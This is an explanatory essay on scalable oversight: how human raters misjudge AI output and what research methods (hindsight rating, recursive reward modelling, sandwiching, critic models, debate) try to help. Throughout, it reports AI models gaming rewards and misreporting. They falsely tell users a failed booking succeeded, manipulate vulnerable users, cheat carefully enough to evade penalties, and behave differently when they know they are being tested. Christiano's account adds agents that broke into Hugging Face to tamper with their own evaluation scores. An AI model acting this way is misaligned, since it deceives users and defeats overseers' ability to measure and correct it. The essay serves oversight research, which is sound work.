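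OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Results from the usual automated tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

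OpenAI noticed the fault within days because so many people were using the model and complaining in public. A single flattering answer is pleasant and may be deserved, and the user rating it can't tell that the model flatters everyone. The pattern is much easier to see across many conversations. A less obvious fault, such as leaving out a medical warning, would probably have produced fewer complaints.

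In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models more directly to win users' approval. Other language models played the users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The trained models learned harmful ways to win approval. For instance, a model would tell a user that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, which is deceptive inflation in almost the form that Lang and colleagues describe.

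In one experiment, only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation. The model learned to recognise and manipulate them, while behaving well towards nearly everyone else. A developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Safety training and filters on the training data helped in some cases, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

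The simulated users are a limitation, because the researchers chose how gullible to make them and what they would reward. Real people might object to behaviour that a language model playing a user accepts. But the experiment's finding requires only a small group of gullible people whom the model can identify from what they write.

### Judging after the consequences are known

All these raters judged before they knew the outcome. The user whose booking had failed was satisfied when the conversation ended, but would have been furious at the hotel desk. One response is therefore to ask raters to judge later.

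In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advise people, for example on which product to buy. If customers rate the chatbot straight after the conversation, it can do well by claiming that a product has the feature they want. If they first find out whether the product has it, a false claim earns a bad rating. Waiting for real purchases would make training very slow, so the researchers used a language model to simulate what would happen to the customer before collecting the rating, a method they call *hindsight simulation*.

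Training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied at the time but left them worse off. When the chatbot was trained on ratings given in hindsight, customers' satisfaction again matched how well they fared. The researchers also tested the chatbots on human participants, who achieved their goals more often with the one trained on hindsight ratings. They also gave it higher satisfaction ratings, although its training had used only simulated consequences.

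In the software log example, a rater who has tried to use the software knows whether it works, so their estimates equal the true values. Normal behaviour then comes first with 7 points, followed by the detailed report and the suppressed errors. Hindsight removes the reasons for both deceptive inflation and overjustification without requiring the rater to know anything about installing software. This is a promising way to keep non-experts useful, because they are often good judges of how something turned out for them.

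Waiting to see the consequences before rating works best when they arrive soon, are easy to notice and have a clear cause. For example, a customer discovers within a day that a television lacks a feature. Waiting works poorly for a family's long-term investment plan, and often for medical treatment, since a patient who recovers may have recovered without the treatment. It also doesn't help when a single failure would be catastrophic.

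Simulation avoids the wait, but it requires a model that can predict the consequences. This was fairly simple for shopping, because the simulator had access to the true list of features. For a new drug, the simulator would need to include the side effects the rater is worried about. If the simulator and the rater's judgment both rest on the false belief that the drug is safe, the simulation will show a healthy patient, and the rating in hindsight will repeat the original mistake.

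### Christiano on models trained to score well

Nine years after the 2017 paper, its first author, Christiano, was much more worried about this kind of failure. In the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto in November 2026, he argued that AI systems might take control from people within the next three years. He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke only for himself. According to the introduction published with the lectures, he believes that current training methods produce models that want high scores and that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them.

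The same introduction reports his view that penalising cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. MeteoWeb's *Il rischio di un controllo da parte dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) adds that developers keep the models that have learned to score highest. An example with invented numbers shows why penalties can backfire. Suppose honest work earns 5 points, undetected cheating earns 8, and detected cheating loses 10. Clumsy cheating that the developer catches half the time earns $0.5 \times 8 - 0.5 \times 10 = -1$ on average, so training eliminates it. Careful cheating that the developer catches one time in ten earns $0.9 \times 8 - 0.1 \times 10 = 6.2$, more than honest work.

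A penalty above 22 points would also deter the careful cheating, at least until the model found something that the developer catches even less often. Better detection would help more reliably, but a rater can still penalise only what they recognise as wrong.

Christiano's main example was an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and code. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports his account of what happened. According to Christiano, the agents found cheating was the quickest way to complete their tasks and realised they would lose points if the evaluators found out. They attacked the site to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them, and ended up giving themselves high scores.

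These agents gathered information about their evaluation and interfered with it, whereas the robot hand only had to look right on camera. The agents were pursuing the score of an automated test, so the incident is not direct evidence about human raters. It does support the broader claim that training agents hard to maximize any imperfect score can lead them to cheat, whether the score comes from people or a program.

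Researchers disagree about how far such behaviour spreads. According to thezvi's paraphrase in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano predicted that models will aim for high scores in training and carry that aim into the real world. An experiment at Anthropic gives partial evidence against this. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, also cheated on other graded tasks. But it behaved no worse than the ordinary model when nothing suggested it was being graded, and it still refused to help with a terrorist plot.

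The exception came when the researchers told the model that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. They could then get it to do things it otherwise refused to do. The cheating therefore seems to depend on whether the model treats a situation as a test. That is reassuring for ordinary conversations, but less so for an agent whose real work also involves scores, reviews and thumbs-up buttons.

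A model's behaviour is also harder to measure when the model recognises tests. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested", and reports his view that they already adjust to what they think an evaluator wants. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the same concern, but reports that models that reasoned a lot about being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. So a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, which suggests that such tests remain useful for comparing models even when the exact rates are wrong.

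These problems are easier to manage when someone can establish what actually happened. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that overseeing systems less capable than people should not be very hard, because a person can read a record of what the system did and judge it directly. Oversight becomes difficult when the overseer has no way to obtain the true answer. Christiano expects this to happen soon in AI research. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he predicts that people will find large parts of the work extremely hard to follow, so they will have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems, which may be able to disguise what they are doing.

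## Helping raters judge what they cannot judge alone

When raters cannot judge a piece of work alone, a developer can give them an assistant that searches it, summarises it or points out its flaws. For long or technical work, the only assistant fast and knowledgeable enough may be another AI system. The rater has to decide how far to trust the assistant, so this approach works only if the assistant's help is easier to judge than the work.

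### Training one agent to help judge the next

Leike and colleagues proposed building this kind of help in stages, a method they call *recursive reward modelling*. A developer first trains an agent, $A_1$, on a task that people can judge unaided. $A_1$ then helps people judge the work of a second agent, $A_2$, which learns a harder task from these assisted judgements. $A_2$ helps people train $A_3$, and so on.

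One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. A rater would need many hours to read two novels and choose the better one, and training would take thousands of such choices. With assistants, the process might go like this:

1. Raters train several assistants with ordinary comparisons. One assistant summarises plots, another checks spelling and grammar, and others describe how the characters develop or assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so they can also judge whether an assistant has done them well.
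2. The novelist agent writes two novels, and the assistants report on both.
3. A rater reads the reports and chooses the better novel.
4. A reward model learns from many such choices and supplies the novelist's reward.

Each assistant's job has to be simpler and narrower than the job it helps to judge, and this depends on Assumption 2. The assistants must also cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether a plot comes from a published book, the novelist can earn high rewards with a copied plot. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions.

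They leave open whether errors accumulate from stage to stage. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let $e_k$ be the share of judgements at stage $k$ that are wrong. Suppose each stage adds new errors at a rate $d$ and multiplies the previous stage's errors by $c$:

$$e_k = c\,e_{k-1} + d$$

If $d$ is 2% and $c$ is 0.5, the error rate never exceeds 4%, however many stages follow. If $c$ is 1.5, it rises from 2% at the first stage to 26% at the fifth. Leike and colleagues hope to keep errors small by using several assistants at once, or by training agents to look for and counteract mistakes. If that works, the case for trusting the last agent resembles a mathematical proof by induction, in which each step depends on the one before.

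The method could also help with the problem of confirming that work has no flaws. In logical notation, the goal is

$$\exists x\ \forall y\ \ \varphi(x, y)$$

or "there is a piece of work $x$ that survives every criticism $y$". The agent proposes $x$, an assistant searches for the most damaging $y$, and the rater has to judge only that one criticism. A weak assistant may miss the criticism that matters, however, and then the rater will approve the work.

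### Sandwiching: a test with experts in reserve

To test whether an assistant improves raters' judgements, researchers need something to compare those judgements with. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed using tasks at which a model is better than typical people but worse than experts. She called the method *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between theirs.

In the procedure Bowman and colleagues describe, non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or anything experts have written. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts score the result. If the score is poor, the researchers change the method and try again. They hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to score the work of a system that outperforms every expert.

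Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has memorised far more medical research than any doctor, but also outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. A group with no medical training would have to get sound advice from it without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature. They might accept only answers that the model gives consistently and supports with reasonable evidence, but this would fail if the model were consistently wrong.

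Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version in which participants could chat with a model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Participants answered four-option questions from two sets, MMLU and QuALITY. The MMLU questions came largely from practice exams and often required specialist knowledge. For QuALITY, the reading questions that Wen and colleagues later used, participants had five minutes for a story of about 5,000 words.

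| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Reading questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model beat the model's best results by about ten percentage points, and they beat people working alone by 18 points on the exam questions and 28 on the reading questions. Only four people worked on each task, though. The researchers had excluded one person from each group of five for doing better unaided than the model did. This followed the logic of sandwiching, but it removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which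 ways of questioning the model worked, but raters of a more capable system would have no such feedback.

Help from the model also made people more confident, sometimes too confident. On the exam questions where the four people's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, that vote was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues sometimes saw participants accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to check them.

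It is also unclear how much the participants were evaluating the model's answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer exam questions correctly. They suggest that some of the benefit came from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

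A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a participant knows the answers to a share $k$ of the exam questions and guesses the rest. A score of 57.2% alone means that $k + (1-k)/4 = 0.572$, so $k$ is about 0.43. If the participant keeps those answers and copies the model's direct answer to every other question, the expected score is

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.76$$

The actual score was 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, since the model probably does worse on questions that people find hard. Still, people could have achieved most of the improvement without catching any of the model's mistakes. This strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question that its raters can.

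The reading questions are better evidence that an assistant can help people judge, because participants could not have known the answers beforehand. They found it useful to ask the model for a quotation and then look for it in the story. A quotation is easy to check, even for someone without time to read the whole text.

### Models that point out flaws

An assistant can also criticise a specific piece of work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI language models to imitate human criticisms of short answers to questions about a passage. Raters then looked for as many flaws as they could in new answers. Some worked alone, and others also saw eight criticisms written by the model.

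Some answers came from people who had planted a flaw that was hard to detect. These writers later checked whether raters had found it and whether the raters' other criticisms were valid.

| | Raters alone | Raters with the model's criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written answers in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those answers, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws that raters found | 27% | 45% |
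| Raters' criticisms that the writers considered valid | 73% | 71% |

Raters who had the model's help found more flaws, and the share of their criticisms that were valid hardly fell, so they were not accepting everything it suggested. But they still missed more than half of the planted flaws, and most of the additional flaws they found were minor.

RLHF usually relies on comparisons, and helping raters make these was less successful. In an earlier experiment, Saunders and colleagues gave raters criticisms of the answers they were comparing and measured their accuracy against the combined judgment of five unaided people. Criticisms written by people made raters significantly more accurate, but the improvement from model-written ones was too small to distinguish from chance. People needed at most about ten minutes to judge the answers, so there was little room for improvement.

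Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model could state the flaws it could detect. They had it write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. In one, the researchers kept the answer that the model estimated was less likely to contain a flaw. In the other, the model criticised both answers, a person rated how serious the criticisms were, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious ones. On questions about passages, the model's estimates led to better choices than its criticisms did, and this gap did not shrink in larger models.

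One explanation is that the model detects flaws it cannot describe. Another is that it only recognises the writing style of people whose answers tend to be poor. The gap was in the same direction for logic puzzles but reversed for addition, where criticisms led to better choices.

A developer could use the model's estimates as a reward and ignore its criticisms. But the model learned to make these estimates from raters' judgements, so if the raters consistently overlooked some kind of flaw, the estimates would probably not account for it either. A number alone also gives the rater nothing to check.

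### CriticGPT

OpenAI later used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticizes computer code, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. The training required people to judge criticisms of code, which is difficult when nobody knows what is wrong with the code. So OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors then ranked several criticisms of the altered program. Since they knew about at least one serious bug, they could easily tell which criticisms had caught it.

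The contractors also had access to a critic model while they worked, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs harder to find, and the critic trained on them learned to catch less obvious bugs.

The human reviewers in the comparison came from the group of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. For errors ChatGPT had made on its own, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the human reviews being short, then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge, such as not knowing a particular software library.

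The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer reviews caught more real bugs but contained more false alarms and trivial complaints. The researchers controlled this by generating 28 samples for each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{score} = r + \lambda n$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages the review criticises, and $\lambda$ sets how much length counts. A developer who fears missing a bug can raise $\lambda$ and accept more false alarms.

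Having a person edit the critic's review can also reduce false alarms. Teams of contractors and critics caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but invented fewer. Contractors often deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own, so they mainly filtered its review.

Both main sets of test programs contained known bugs, whereas raters in ordinary use also see correct programs. To use invented numbers rather than CriticGPT's, suppose 10% of programs are faulty, and a critic flags 80% of the faulty programs and 20% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 programs, it flags 80 that are faulty and 180 that are correct, so only 31% of its alarms are justified. As programs improve, that share falls further, and raters need more skill to tell justified alarms from false ones. A non-expert who cannot read code could not filter out the false alarms as these contractors did.

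Criticising a solution is not always easier than producing one. Recchia and colleagues cite Sinha and others, who found that language models often fail to show what is wrong with a subtly incorrect program even when they can write a correct one from scratch.

### Debate between two copies of a model

A critic can mislead a rater by inventing flaws, and a natural remedy is to let another model reply. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks one. Each debater is rewarded for convincing the judge, so it has a reason to expose the other's false claims. But the debater with the wrong answer will also look for the most convincing evidence it can find, so debate helps only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones against an equally skilled opponent.

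Most early experiments used people as debaters, and Saunders and colleagues describe the results as mixed. For instance, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions.

Later studies of debate had better results. According to Recchia and colleagues, Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) both found that judges did better with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues also found that stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not the advisers were right.

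These experiments gave the debaters an important advantage, because they had a text that the judges had not read. McAleese and colleagues point out that research on debate had mainly used questions about short science-fiction stories. The honest side could often quote a passage from the story that settled the matter. This is a reasonable model of a dispute about what a long document contains. It is less like one over whether an experiment supports a theory, where both sides may agree on every quotation and the judge has to follow the reasoning.

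Comparing debate with consultancy also made debate look better. The researchers assigned the adviser the correct answer only half the time, so a judge who always accepted the advice would score 50%. A real AI system would normally argue for its own answer, an arrangement called *open consultancy*. If the system is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores 75%, and debate has to beat that score to be worth using. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any such method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the adviser.

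Kenton and colleagues tested debate against open consultancy in 2024, but with weak language models as judges. Recchia and colleagues report that debate had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy. Debate improved judgements when the stronger model was wrong but worsened them when that model was right. This trade-off could still be worthwhile if wrongly accepting an answer is much worse than wrongly rejecting one.

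### When raters already know the model's answer

Recchia and colleagues tested two simple aids under conditions closer to real use, telling people that a model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked and then answered again. Half first read an argument by the model for each option, much like a debate with one turn per side.

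People were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to the model. But the model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Those who had read arguments for both sides scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

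The second experiment gave people much more time and let them use the internet. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 similar questions. For each one, they gave an initial opinion, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4.

| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
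| The same, with GPT-4's list of questions | 73% |
| Online research only (10 people) | 73% |
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |

The 106 freelancers did roughly 1,700 hours of research, at 20 minutes per question, without improving on the answer they had been given. Their research even made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues blame *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, someone checking a wrong legal answer might confirm that the law it cites exists and take this as support for its conclusion.

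The two best people in the group without GPT-4 scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen its answers. That group had only ten people, so this may be luck, but it suggests that it was possible for non-experts to research the questions. The list of questions was also weak help, since experts thought only about 40% of the items were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction. A better list, or a full debate, might have worked.

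Broader research on people working with AI has found similar results. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues, who reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the people were better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better, as it is on the tasks scalable oversight is meant for.

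One easy precaution is to have raters form an opinion before they see the model's answer. Bowman and colleagues cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which people worked less well with an AI system when it presented its answer first. But the freelancers recorded an initial opinion, and it did not protect them. Raters may also guess what the model would say, especially when they are judging a system because of its reputation for being right.

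### AI against expert persuaders

Both consultancy and debate expose raters to arguments from a system that may be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current systems are. People in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with people who chatted about something unrelated.

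| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. When 43 of them returned after studying the AI's methods and their own transcripts, they still lost to it by 4.1 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited its replies to about 50 words and delayed each one by about a minute and a half.

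The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers limited it. At the median conversation length of 14 minutes, 37 claims is one every 23 seconds, far too many for anyone to check. The total number of claims was a better predictor of opinion change than the number of accurate claims. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05).

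This is a serious warning for a rater who relies on one AI adviser. It is weaker evidence against debate, because these conversations had no opponent to point out false claims, and two equally persuasive debaters might offset each other's influence. Participants were also giving opinions about policy, which have no correct answer, and nobody had asked them to check facts. Most of the effect had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, but a rater usually gives a verdict soon after reading the argument, so the fading offers little reassurance about training.

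The limits on length and speed suggest a safeguard. A developer could allow each debater or critic only a few short claims and give the rater time to check them. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that limits like these make an AI system less persuasive, but that doesn't mean they make raters more accurate, so their effect on accuracy would need a separate test.

### Learning more than the labels contain

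A developer can train a model on raters' poor judgements instead of improving them, and hope that the model learns something better. This is called *weak-to-strong generalisation*. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones to see whether a strong model could become more accurate than its teacher.

A strong model can outperform its weak teacher because it has already learned a lot before the training begins. Suppose a weak teacher marks statements as true or false and gets 20% of them wrong at random. If the strong model already distinguishes true statements from false ones, the simple rule "mark the true ones as true" fits 80% of the labels. The other 20% follow no pattern, so the model can fit them only by memorising them. The model may therefore be right much more often than its teacher on new statements.

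Now suppose the teacher labels everything correctly except false statements in confident language, which it always marks as true. The rule "mark a statement as true if it is true or sounds confident" then fits every label. A strong model can learn that rule, and longer training on the same labels makes this more likely. Human raters make this kind of mistake too, like the crowd workers who overlooked errors in assertive answers. Weak labels are therefore more promising when raters' mistakes are careless and varied than when the same thing fools most of them.

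Researchers can measure success by how much of the accuracy gap between teacher and student the training closes. For example, a teacher might be right 60% of the time, while the student reaches 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the teacher's labels. The teacher's labels have then closed half of the gap. This measure requires correct labels, so it works only on tasks with known answers. On a task beyond every expert, a developer would have to assume that the student generalises as it did on easier tasks.

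Developers can combine the two approaches by helping raters and hoping that the model generalises from their better judgements. The results from McAleese and colleagues are somewhat encouraging. CriticGPT learned mostly from code in which contractors had planted bugs, yet it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, and most of those tasks did not involve code. It had therefore learned something more general than how to find planted bugs.

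### Are these methods in use?

Bodkin and colleagues state that no frontier AI laboratory has been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. CriticGPT comes closest to a counterexample. OpenAI tested it on material from ChatGPT's training process, with contractors from the same group, and it found real mistakes in that material. But the test does not establish that OpenAI later trained a released model on judgements made with CriticGPT's help. Undocumented use is also possible, since companies do not publish every detail of how they train their models.

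AI systems do check each other's work in a looser sense. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, as saying that staff have little choice but to have one copy of GPT-6 Astra read what another has produced. They also cite Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as saying that in the company's software development, automatic reviews check the agents' work and people step in only by exception.

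This resembles the first half of recursive reward modelling, in which one agent examines the work of another. In the second half, a person uses the result to judge the work better, and a test with experts checks whether the judgement has improved. Automatic review can find many bugs without this second half. But if the reviewing model misses the same faults as the model that wrote the code, a person who steps in only when the reviewer flags a problem will never see them.
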